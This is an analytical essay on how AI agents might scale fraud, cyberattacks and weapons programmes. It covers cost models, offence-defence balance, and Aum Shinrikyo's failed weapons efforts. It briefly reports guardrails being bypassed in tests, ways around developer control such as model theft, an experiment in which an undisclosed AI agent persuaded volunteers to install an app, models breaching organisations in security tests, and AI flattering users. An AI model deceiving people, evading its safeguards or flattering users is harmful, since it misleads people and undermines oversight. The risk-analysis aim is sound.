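# How advanced AI could automate harmful operations at scale, with nuclear weapons as an example

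## What it means to automate a harmful operation

Someone who runs a telephone fraud with a hundred callers has to recruit, train, pay and supervise them, and any of them can quit, steal from the takings or talk to the police. One person could run the same fraud with a hundred AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. That person would not have to recruit or train callers and would avoid most of the risk of betrayal, but would still have to pay for computing and get the victims' money to somebody who can spend it.

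Such a fraud is a harmful operation, meaning an organised series of tasks that ends in serious harm to others. Hacking campaigns and weapons programmes are other examples. The people behind a harmful operation may be a state actor, meaning a government or a body working for one, or a non-state actor, meaning any other group or individual. Large harmful operations have usually needed many skilled and willing people, and this has given some protection because such people are hard to find and hard to keep quiet. AI weakens that protection to the extent that it can do their work, though the effect depends on the operation. Building a nuclear weapon, for instance, takes scarce material as well as labour.

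### Assistance and automation

Romance-baiting is a fraud in which a stranger befriends a victim by text message over weeks or months and then steers them into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from the compounds in Southeast Asia where criminal syndicates run the fraud. Many of the insiders had been trafficked and had worked under threat of violence. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked from scripts to find victims and win their trust. The other 13% took the victims' money, laundered it, and ran the technology and the business.

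From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed in that period said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in a victim's messages, had the model translate them or draft a reply, and pasted the reply back into the chat. In these cases AI was assisting a person with a task. A task is automated when the AI does it and the person only sets the goal or approves the results. Gressel and colleagues came across reports of syndicates automating the first contact with victims, but no reports of a syndicate fully automating the trust-building, let alone the whole fraud.

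The researchers tested whether an agent could do the trust-building. They had 22 volunteers chat by text for a week with two partners, without telling them that one was an AI agent. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers (46%) complied with the agent's request and four (18%) with the human's. The size of that gap deserves little weight, because the sample was small, the two partners recommended different apps, and the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, whereas a real scammer may have months of practice. But even rough parity would matter, since the syndicates staff this stage with people who have a script and a few weeks' training.

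Insiders said the syndicates had not gone further mainly because trafficked labour was still cheaper than the models. They also said that senior specialists handle the last stage, where the victim hands over large sums, because one mistake there can waste weeks of work. Cost looks like the weaker of these two barriers. OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by 80% in July 2026, according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026). The specialists are harder to replace. If agents took over all the scripted chat in the Myanmar division, some forty people would remain, and the fraud could grow only as fast as they could deal with the victims the agents sent them. A bottleneck is a step or input that limits the whole operation like this, however cheap the other steps become.

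The value of automation also depends on what an actor could already do. Uplift is how much more an actor can do with AI than with other available means, such as a search engine. Software that holds conversations at low cost adds little for a syndicate with three hundred captive workers, but a great deal for a single fraudster with no compound or guards.

Measuring uplift therefore requires a comparison group, and the result depends on which group is chosen. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measured uplift on a legitimate task in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It gave participants eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster, and randomly assigned them to a newer model, Claude Fable 5, or an older one, Claude Opus 4.6. The participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.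 Because both groups had AI, this figure is the uplift of the newer model over the older one. The uplift would presumably have been larger compared with people who had no AI.

### Three meanings of scale

People who warn that AI will let attackers work "at scale" often mean that one operation will reach more targets at once. In a fraud run by a hundred AI agents, for example, each conversation is separate and the hundredth is no harder than the first, so the agents only need to be good enough to handle one conversation and repeat it with other targets.

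A larger or more complex operation is different because its parts depend on each other. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, since the problems could be split among many people or agents. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair uncovers new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. A gang that can buy ten thousand competent chats may therefore still be unable to run a project that would take a team of engineers ten thousand hours.

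Scale can also mean speed, where the same operation is carried out against the same targets in less time. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete successfully. Speed matters most when someone is trying to respond. If a company takes a day to notice an intruder in its network, it has time to interrupt an intrusion that takes a week, but not one that automation has shortened to an afternoon. Faster work helps least when the main delay is waiting for a delivery or for a machine to finish.

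### Misuse, and how the idea developed

All these cases are misuse, because the AI does what a harmful user wants. An AI that acts against its user's wishes is a separate danger. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* distinguishes the two by whether the harm results from the decisions of the people using the AI or from those of an AI working directly against its operators. The second danger is also real. In July 2026, AI Central reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had breached real organisations during security tests. But the two dangers call for different remedies. Making an AI more obedient helps against an AI that defies its operators, but it does nothing against a fraudster, because the fraudster also wants the AI to obey.

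Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, covered both worries in an early write-up, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Most of it dealt with loss of control, but a short passage on peace and security considered how governments or other organisations might use AI. A system with superhuman ability in programming, strategic planning and research could be a powerful tool for them, and might even automate the management and strategy of a country's military operations. If one nation expected a rival to make such advances, that expectation could upset nuclear deterrence between them even before the AI existed. Dario Amodei, then a scientific adviser to the organisation and now the head of Anthropic, suggested that this might be among the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI.

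A year later Holden Karnofsky, writing for the same organisation, named this category "misuse risks" in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity* (2016). He distinguished them from "accident risks", in which an AI pursues a goal that its makers did not intend. He envisaged AI contributing to misuse indirectly, by speeding up the development of some very powerful technology that would then serve "authoritarians, terrorists, or other power-seeking individuals or institutions". He added that misuse should not dominate thinking about AI, and that neither kind of risk applied to the systems of 2016.

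Both documents discussed machines that nobody had built, and neither had any data on misuse. More detailed treatments followed, including a 2018 report by Miles Brundage and colleagues and a 2026 essay by Amodei, and the worry spread well beyond philanthropy. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* cites a 2023 survey that asked 1,345 AI researchers about a list of scenarios. Of the researchers, 73% were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would let dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and the same share were as concerned about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. The survey could not separate those who thought a scenario likely from those who thought it unlikely but disastrous, so its results are not a forecast.

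### Guardrails and open-weight models

AI developers try to prevent misuse with guardrails, which are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm, such as trained refusals, filters and account bans. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that developers increasingly combine guardrails in training, deployment and later monitoring, so that if one fails, others may still prevent misuse. It also reports that skilled attackers in tests still got past the guardrails about half the time when they had ten attempts.

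Much of this no longer applies to an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run its files and the developer cannot monitor or withdraw it. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* reports, citing the 2026 edition of the same review, that misuse of such models is harder to prevent and trace. 80,000 Hours considers it less likely that terrorists or rogue states would have AI able to create new weapons of mass destruction, since large companies and a few governments will probably control it. But it lists using open-weight models, stealing a model and defeating its guardrails as ways around that control.

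### What AI agents can do in late 2026

Agents can now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR rates agents by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its test tasks could not give reliable measurements above sixteen hours, or two working days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed on their own 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. By mid-October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four agents working at once, and over a tenth had at least sixteen, according to a Russian account of the company's figures, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно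 выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Agents do worse where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the best open-weight model on 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the best closed model of 93 days earlier. On cyber tasks, open-weight models are six to seven months behind, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

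The weakness in judgment is less reassuring than it may seem, because many steps in a fraud or a hack are easy to check, such as whether the victim paid or the password worked. Judgment is needed to choose a target or decide what to do after a plan has failed.

The short lag of open-weight models also applies only to the largest of them, which few people can run at home. The files of Kimi K3, released in July 2026, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a set-up of 64 or more specialised chips for running it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model of any size scored three points below the closed leader, while the best one that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below the top. A lone attacker would probably have to accept a much weaker model or rent the hardware from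 a company that might notice, a choice a government would not face. Large teams of agents are also expensive to run on hard problems. OpenAI puts the median researcher's use in October at $2,400 a day at list prices.

### The evidence and the question to ask of it

Several kinds of evidence bear on how much harm automation could add. Economic models predict what attackers would do if labour became cheap, but their assumptions may not hold. The history of terrorist groups, computer worms and nuclear programmes shows what held people up before AI agents existed, and surveys record what specialists expect to change. Controlled tests measure what an AI model can do in an artificial setting, often without anyone trying to stop it. Incident reports describe what criminals and governments have done with AI, but only the cases that somebody noticed and chose to publish. For each piece of evidence,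 the question is what the bottleneck was and whether automation removed it.

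## How cheap machine labour changes what an attacker can do

Long before AI agents existed, economists and security researchers built models of how attackers respond when their costs change. Most of these models are only a line or two of arithmetic. They leave out a great deal, but they help show which operations cheap labour would transform and which it would barely affect.

### What it costs to try one target

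For a criminal who works for money, an attack is profitable on average when p·v > c, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, v is the money a success brings in, and c is the cost of each attempt. Suppose one attempt in a hundred succeeds. If each attempt takes an hour of paid work and costs $20, a success has to bring in more than $2,000 on average. If software makes the same attempt for $0.20, a success has to bring in only more than $20, which makes many more people profitable targets.

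*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) uses the costs of attacks to explain why most internet users escape harm even though they neglect basic precautions. It calls an attack scalable if its cost grows more slowly than the number of targets, as the cost of spam does. A non-scalable attack takes effort for each target, so doubling the number of targets doubles the cost.

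In one spam campaign that Herley discusses, 350 million emails brought in $2,800. At the minimum wage, that would pay for an hour's work on each of 386 targets. Personalised phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into giving away something like a password, do work better than generic ones. In one experiment, 72% of people fell for a personalised email and 16% for a generic one. But a success rate 4.5 times higher cannot make up for an audience some 900,000 times smaller. The spammer could not afford to personalise all 350 million emails either, because the better success rate would cover the cost only if personalising added no more than a few thousandths of a cent per email.

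Targeted attackers therefore had to look for people who were both rich and visibly so. By Herley's figures, wealth is so concentrated that only 1.8% of Americans had more than the average. Everyone else was partly protected because they weren't worth an hour of a criminal's time. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the names are worth.

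Miles Brundage and colleagues drew on Herley's paper in their 2018 report on the malicious use of AI. They wrote that attackers often have to trade the scale of their attacks against how well each one works, and that AI would make this trade-off less severe. They expected AI to let more people carry out attacks that now take skilled labour, let existing attackers strike more often, and make it worthwhile to attack people who were not worth the trouble before.

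In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) applied the same reasoning to hacking. They define the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and learning to exploit it. A program with 10,000 users is probably easier to break into than one with ten million, but not a thousand times easier, so attackers have mostly left obscure programs alone. They have also tended to make the same demand of every victim, because working out what each one would pay most to protect took too much labour. Cheap machine labour makes it more practical to attack obscure programs and to tailor demands to each victim. Carlini and colleagues doubted that it would help governments much, because they already have all the skilled people they need, but that judgment rested partly on the models of early 2025, which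 were worse than expert hackers.

The success rate, p, may change along with the cost. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) treats p as something attackers and defenders can both change by spending money, and predicts that AI will raise the success an attacker gets for each dollar spent. Building the tool also adds a fixed cost. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) put this at about 260 hours of work for an automated system that writes personalised phishing emails. Even with that work included, the system was more profitable than human experts against a group of around 5,000 people. The 260 hours is an estimate from the researchers' own project, and the time needed has probably fallen now that agents can write much of the software.

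Besides the attack itself, c has to cover finding people worth attacking and turning access into money (Herley, 2016, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*). Leaving these out can make crime look easier than it is.

Victims are hard to find when they are rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 would fall for a fraud, and the fraudster needs one attempt in twenty to succeed to break even. The fraudster then needs a visible trait that is about 500 times as common among those who would fall for it as among everyone else. Such a trait is hard to find. For comparison, a mammogram is about 15 times as likely to come back positive for a woman who has breast cancer as for one who does not. But if the cost of an attempt falls a hundredfold, the fraudster can break even with one success in 2,000. The trait then only has to be about five times as common, so a decent mailing list might be enough.

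Cheap machine labour does less to reduce the other cost, that of moving the stolen money. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves have relied on money mules, people who accept the stolen money and send it on irreversibly. Each mule can make only one or two transfers. Herley concluded that the supply of mules limited the business of stealing bank passwords, and that this was why stolen passwords sold for a tiny fraction of the account balances. A machine that stole ten times as many passwords would mostly have lowered their price. Criminals have since found other routes, such as cryptocurrency, but the fraud syndicates in Myanmar still employed staff to launder the proceeds.

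### Chains of steps and repeated tries

Most operations take several steps and fail if any step fails. An operation with ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, succeeds about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Small gains in the reliability of each step raise that figure quickly. It rises to 35% when each step works 90% of the time, and to 90% when each step works 99% of the time.

Repetition can make up for poor reliability. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) considers an attacker who has to get past n defences, each of which fails with probability p, and gives the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds as 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ. With ten defences that each fail 80% of the time, twenty attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one success. An attacker using a human crew would have to pay twenty times the wages for those attempts,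 while one using an AI agent would need twenty times the computing.

The attacker does even better if it is obvious which step failed. An attacker who has to start over after every failure will need about 42 steps on average to get through a chain of ten, compared with 12.5 for one who can repeat just the failed step. An agent that cannot tell that step four went wrong will carry on to step ten, which is one reason why agents' weakness on tasks without clear feedback matters so much.

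Retries help an attacker only under certain conditions, and the one people most easily forget is that the attempts must be independent. Twenty copies of one AI model may all make the same mistake. If they always fail for the same reason, the chance of success stays at 11% however many copies the attacker runs. Lohn points out that existing automated attacks behave much like this. A computer worm sends out vast numbers of identical copies, and against any given target they usually all succeed or all fail. AI agents could instead try something new each time. With twenty copies, the chance of success could be anywhere between 11% and 90%, depending on how much their attempts differ, which is an empirical question.

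Failed attempts can also alert the defender. Suppose each failed attempt on the ten-step chain has a one in ten chance of doing so, and the defender then shuts the attacker out for good. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker's chance of succeeding is about 55%. If half of all failures alert the defender, that chance falls to 19%.

Lohn considers a much larger case, in which 100,000 attackers each learn from their failures, so a defence that an attacker has beaten stays broken for that attacker. The target has 15 defences, each of which takes about twenty attempts to beat, and each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected. The chance that any attacker gets through all 15 is below 5%. Doubling the number of attackers would raise it to roughly 9%, whereas doubling the chance of detection would cut it to less than one in ten million. The calculation assumes that the defender repairs everything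 an intruder has broken as soon as it detects the intruder. The result is encouraging for a bank or a large software company, but much less so for a small firm with few, outdated defences.

The last condition is that the attacker loses little when an attempt fails, as when nobody answers a phishing email. Carlini and colleagues note that AI models' tendency to make things up, which rules them out of many safety-critical jobs, matters little to a thief. If 10% of attempted break-ins fail because the model reported a flaw that did not exist, the thief loses 10% of the value. But an attacker may get only one attempt if each one uses up something that took years to make.

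### The work that remains

If AI did a share s of the work in an operation for free, people would still have to do the rest, so the total effort would fall by a factor of at most 1/(1−s). At best, the operation would take half the effort if s is 50%, and a tenth if s is 90%. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program will run when only part of it speeds up.

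The last few tasks to be automated matter more than the early ones. Automating half the work in an operation cuts the human labour it needs by a factor of two, and going from half to 90% cuts it by another factor of five. Going from 90% to 99% cuts it by a further factor of ten, although this removes only 9% of the original work. An attacker whose AI can do nearly everything in an operation therefore needs far less human labour than one whose AI can do most of it.

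For the Myanmar fraud division, where 87% of the staff worked from scripts, the formula gives a factor of 7.7 at most. Even that is an overestimate, because the formula treats an hour of a money launderer's time as equal to an hour of scripted chat. The same arithmetic applies to time. If half of a project is spent waiting for deliveries and agents do the other half ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast.

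The limit of 1/(1−s) on what automation can save applies only if the attacker keeps the same plan, and a clever attacker will change it. When one input becomes nearly free, people use more of it to save on the others. A fraudster with unlimited automated conversation can screen thousands of people and pass only the most promising to the few human specialists. An engineering team with unlimited calculation may need fewer physical tests.

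Substituting AI for human labour also has limits, and a nuclear weapon is the standard example. Nobody can make one without fissile material, meaning enriched uranium or plutonium. A group with enough material for one weapon can make only one, whether it has ten engineers or ten thousand AI agents. Producing the material mainly requires industrial plant, which accounted for most of the spending on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. If the labour that AI could replace made up 20% of the cost of such a programme, the programme would still cost 80% as much with that labour free.

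### More people who could attack

The attackers discussed so far were already carrying out attacks, but cheap machine labour might also enable people who lacked the skill to attack at all. This possibility is central to Dario Amodei's case about mass destruction in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability, and that the same person has seldom had both. Someone with the skill to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a career, a disciplined character and a lot to lose, while the disturbed loner who would like to kill thousands usually has none of these. An AI that could guide the loner through each step would give him the ability without the restraint that usually accompanies it. Amodei worries most about biology but thinks the argument also covers cyberattacks, chemical weapons and nuclear technology.

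He calculates the expected number of capable attackers by multiplying four quantities: the number of people, the share who want to do mass harm, the share of those who have the ability, and the share of those who would see it through. To use invented figures, if one in a million among a billion adults wanted to kill on a huge scale, there would be 1,000 such people. If one in 10,000 of them had the skill, the expected number with both the desire and the skill would be 0.1. If AI gave the skill to one in ten, that number would rise to 100 without anyone becoming more violent. If only one in a hundred of those would then go through with it, the expected number of attackers would be one.

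The argument is weakest on the last factor, as Amodei acknowledges. He thinks the best objection is that people who could use a model to kill may not do so. Unstable people are unpredictable. A biological attack may well infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and does not fit the military fantasies that attract many violent men. It could also take months of patient work, which most disturbed individuals would not manage even with an AI to guide them.

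Amodei replies that this is flimsy protection. Motives can change, the wish has to arise only once, and some people who want to kill are patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were. He would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become possible, but thinks the risk becomes serious when added up over millions of people and several years.

The hijackers do not fit his argument well, however, because they belonged to an organisation with money, training and a plan, and such organisations are far rarer than angry loners. If it takes an organisation to supply the patience, then AI removes one scarcity but leaves intent and organisation about as scarce as before. An AI model cannot rent a building or keep a frightened accomplice calm at the crucial moment. That scarcity is only partly reassuring, because the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, had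 both intent and organisation.

AI may also reduce the number of people a plot needs. A large conspiracy is difficult partly because each member might talk, just as each step in a plan might fail. If each member has a 5% chance of going to the police, a plot with twenty members stays secret 36% of the time and a plot with three members 86% of the time. If AI could replace most of the specialists in an operation that once took twenty, the plot would be much more likely to stay secret, even if the specialists had been easy to find. Governments face a similar problem, because repression has needed officials willing to carry it out.

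Guardrails may keep dangerous skills from a loner while only closed models have them, but not once an open-weight model has them too. Amodei's argument is therefore more a warning about what happens if these skills spread than a forecast of how many attacks they will cause.

### What defenders gain

Defenders can buy the same cheap labour, so the outcome depends on which side gains more when both have more of it. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models the search for unknown software flaws, which attackers want to exploit and defenders want to repair. If a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, both at random, the attacker will on average have found A·(N−D)/N flaws that the defender missed.

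If an attacker and a defender each find ten of a program's 100 flaws, and the defender fixes the ones it finds, the attacker is left with nine that still work. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the attacker has nine again, and if both find all 100, the attacker has none. Extra effort by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later, even though the two are equally matched throughout. This is because they rarely find the same flaws early on, but later the defender has found nearly all of them.

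Garfinkel and Dafoe get the same pattern from a model of a land invasion, in which a defender with few troops leaves gaps along the border but can hold all of it with enough troops. They say the pattern will appear if a defender can hold any point it fully covers and can cover every point by spending enough. Lower spending must also leave gaps the attacker can use, and the attacker must gain almost nothing if every point holds.

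Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Each interceptor has some chance of missing, and a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of them. If each interceptor hits 80% of the time, then on average two of ten missiles will get past ten interceptors, and twenty of a hundred will get past a hundred. The attacker therefore keeps gaining as both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that swarms of defensive drones might do better, because drones can hover and engage several attackers in turn, but they are not sure.

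For software, the effect of automation depends heavily on where the contest between attackers and defenders stands now. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) starts from the observation that there are more known weaknesses than attackers have the capacity to exploit. This suggests that, at least for organisations that are slow to protect themselves, the contest is on the early part of the curve, where attackers are short of labour and AI would supply it. But automation could also help defenders. If both sides search with similar AI models, they may tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap favours the defender, who can repair whatever both have found.

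Their model is too favourable to defenders because it assumes that finding a flaw is as good as repairing it. Somebody still has to write the repair, and then every hospital, school and water company that uses the program has to install it. Open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders with closed models a head start of some months, but that helps little if an organisation takes a year to update its machines. The bottleneck formula applies to defenders too, so if AI does all the searching and none of the installing, the speed of installation limits how quickly they can fix flaws.

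*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) gives some support for this. In a Stackelberg model, one side commits first and the other reacts. Here the defender decides how much to spend on discovery and how much on response, and then the attacker chooses how hard to try. When attacks were very cheap, the best plan put all the extra money into faster response. The expected time under compromise was then 0.30 units and the defender's total cost was 4.10, compared with 0.79 and 6.57 for a defender who could improve only discovery. The units are abstract, so only the direction of the result applies to real networks.

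Defenders are not certain to win in the long run either. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) compares how much a further unit of AI helps each side. In its model, the defender can start with the advantage and lose it as its own investment grows, because one of the ways AI helps the attacker becomes stronger as defensive AI is added. Garfinkel and Dafoe's defender eventually fills every hole because the number of holes is fixed. If defensive AI brings weaknesses of its own, or if people write new software faster than anyone can check it, new holes keep appearing and the defender may never catch up.

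Better AI does not always protect the defender. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a toxic agent designed with a fairly weak model. Even a much stronger model may not easily find a cure for it. Amodei similarly argues that an infection spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require large numbers of people to organise quickly. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where he thinks defence could keep up if people invest in it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether a single balance between offence and defence is worth defining for cyber conflict, because the answer depends on the outcome one cares about, such as the damage done or the temptation to strike first.

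### Which processes matter most

The models suggest that automation adds more to a process when the work is digital, because AI can then do a large share of it and the cost per target follows the price of computing. It also adds more when the attacker can copy the process cheaply, so that the thousandth target costs little more than computing time. Quick feedback lets an agent repeat the step that failed, and tolerance of failure keeps the cost of retrying low. If the process depends on scarce material, that material sets the limit however cheap labour becomes. Fraud by text message and the production of fissile material are close to opposite extremes.

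| Feature | Fraud by text message | Producing fissile material |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | Yes, apart from moving the money | Mostly not, though design and purchasing involve desk work |
| Copyable | Another conversation needs only more computing | More output needs more plant and raw material |
| Quick feedback | The victim replies or does not | Results may take months or years |
| Tolerant of failure | A lost victim costs little | A mistake can waste material or expose the programme |
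| Free of scarce material | Yes | No |

These five features determine how much automation helps an attacker, not how much harm each success does. A fraud may have all five and still take only a few thousand dollars from each victim. A biological weapon has few of them, because laboratory work is physical and slow, but one success could kill millions. A small increase in the chance of a successful biological attack may be worse than a large increase in fraud.

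The online essay *AI and Cheap Weapons* separates weapons whose cost lies mainly in expertise from those whose cost lies mainly in physical materials, and argues that AI will do most to spread the first kind. Cyber weapons depend almost entirely on expertise. The essay holds that non-state actors can afford the equipment for biological weapons but lack the knowledge. Chemical weapons fall in between, because governments control the main ingredients. Even if expertise were free, anyone building nuclear weapons would still have to pay for enrichment and large-scale industry.

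The essay also argues that the price of AI with a given level of skill keeps falling, so many others will later be able to afford a capability that at first only a rich laboratory can, unless governments intervene. In the earlier formulas, c keeps falling after the first dangerous model appears, and the share of people with the ability keeps rising. This is the essay's strongest argument because it does not require any further breakthrough.

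The essay is less convincing when it treats expertise as a single thing that a model either has or lacks. Some of a skilled technician's knowledge is tacit, meaning it is gained by practice and hard to put in writing, so a person following an AI's instructions may still get the physical work wrong. By the list of features, biological weapons should gain less from automation than cyber weapons do, even though both depend on expertise, because a failed experiment takes longer to notice and costs more to repeat. Material limits can also be weaker than they look. The essay suggests that AI might weaken controls on chemical ingredients by finding alternatives that regulators do not watch. Every nuclear design needs fissile material, which makes the nuclear case look more secure, but a government that already has the material may be held back by something else.

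### Numbers that nobody has measured

The results above depend heavily on their inputs. An operation with ten steps that each work 80% of the time has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts. If each step works 60% of the time, the chance falls to 11%. Each reliability figure is plausible for some operations, so the formula alone is not enough to judge whether to worry. The other results likewise depend on the share of work that AI can do, the share of violent people who would see a plan through, and where attackers and defenders are on Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, and a range of values is plausible for each.

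Sometimes it is unclear even what to measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) expresses the danger from AI as a gap between its capabilities and society's means of controlling it, but notes that neither has an agreed unit. The paper keeps the formula as shorthand and does not derive a probability from it. The condition p·v > c has a similar weakness outside ordinary crime. Herley limited his later analysis to attackers who want money. A government that wants a rival's secrets, or a terrorist who wants publicity, also weighs costs against gains, but nobody can put a dollar value on v, and the attack may go ahead even if it loses money.

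*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) proposes tracking the cost of each stage of a cyberattack, much as statisticians track consumer prices, and recording how much each new AI model lowers it. This would show which stages had become cheap and which still held attackers back. Researchers would have to repeat the measurements often, and a low cost in a test would not show whether anyone had the intention, organisation and material to take advantage of it.

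## Past attempts at mass harm by small groups and by software

Past cases can substitute for some of the measurements that the economic models lack. In the 1990s, a Japanese cult with ample money and trained scientists tried to kill on a vast scale and mostly failed. Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have done billions of dollars of damage without anyone controlling them. In the 2010s, a Russian company paid hundreds of people to write political posts by hand, which provides a baseline for judging AI that does the same work.

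### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began as a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and about two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in the United States, Germany and Russia, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* (1996) put its worldwide membership at about 50,000, most of them in Russia. Followers donated hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cult sought out talented young scientists and engineers. Asahara preached that an apocalypse was coming and that only his followers would survive it. In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. Asahara then seems to have decided to start the apocalypse himself.

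*Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) is the fullest account of the cult's weapons. It draws on interviews with former cult leaders, some of them on death row, and letters from them. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the project, and Bleek worked on its early stages.

Between 1990 and 1995 the cult tried several times to spread botulinum toxin or anthrax, mostly from trucks. Its targets included two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace, and it apparently harmed nobody. The cult did kill people with the nerve gas sarin, which members released in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, near the homes of judges expected to rule against the cult, and on five Tokyo subway trains in March 1995. The Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* gives the official toll as 8 dead and 140 injured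 in Matsumoto, and 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured in Tokyo. The World's *30 years since Japan's worst domestic terrorist attack* (2025) counts 14 deaths in Tokyo, twelve on the day and two later. The 5,800 are people who received state compensation, so the figure is a poor measure of how badly the gas hurt them. An early count put the injured at just under 3,800, of whom nearly 1,000 needed hospital treatment.

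### Why the biological weapons failed

Bleek thinks the cult probably never had a dangerous microbe. Its anthrax was a vaccine strain, and it probably never obtained bacteria that made much botulinum toxin. Part of the trouble was that Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, was a virologist and not a specialist in bacteria, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report from the think tank that published the Danzig study. *AI and Cheap Weapons* blames the whole failure on this kind of ignorance and describes the cult as hoping in vain that its vaccine strain would be lethal. But two former members told Danzig's team that the cult knew it had a vaccine strain and planned to make it lethal by genetic engineering, which Bleek considers almost certainly beyond its abilities.

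The cult also lacked practical skill. Its homemade sprayers worked badly, and one member recalled that the first pump it used for anthrax "spouted like a whale". Its cultures also became contaminated. At the launch of the study, Danzig said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", or tacit knowledge.

The cult made all this worse by ignoring bad news. Mice exposed to its botulinum product stayed healthy, as did a member who slipped into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but the cult still sprayed the liquid around Tokyo. Asahara's lieutenants ran the programmes themselves, even driving the trucks, and exaggerated their progress to please him. Rosenau (2001) argues in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* that such groups may be the least suited to this work, because a paranoid atmosphere full of fantasy is bad for scientific judgment. Some members went to Serbia to search Nikola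 Tesla's archive for an earthquake machine. The cult also bought land in Australia, where it hoped to find uranium for nuclear weapons.

Secrecy also slowed the cult's work and lowered its quality. The cult avoided legitimate suppliers of microbes, apparently because the police could have traced an order. When police arrested three leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police did not know existed. CNAS reports that the police were remarkably lax in pursuing the cult, yet scares like this one made the cult shelve its programmes several times.

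Gaps in knowledge would have been the easiest problem for an AI adviser to fix. Endo could have got specialist advice on bacteria at any hour, and the cult would have had less need to recruit outsiders. In the autumn of 1994 it tried and failed to hire Russian chemical-weapons engineers. A sufficiently knowledgeable model without guardrails could have done some of their work without the cult having to approach anyone. But better advice is of little use to people who have already ignored the results of their tests on mice. An AI that reported directly to Asahara might have given him information that his lieutenants withheld, unless it also flattered him, as AI models often do with their users.

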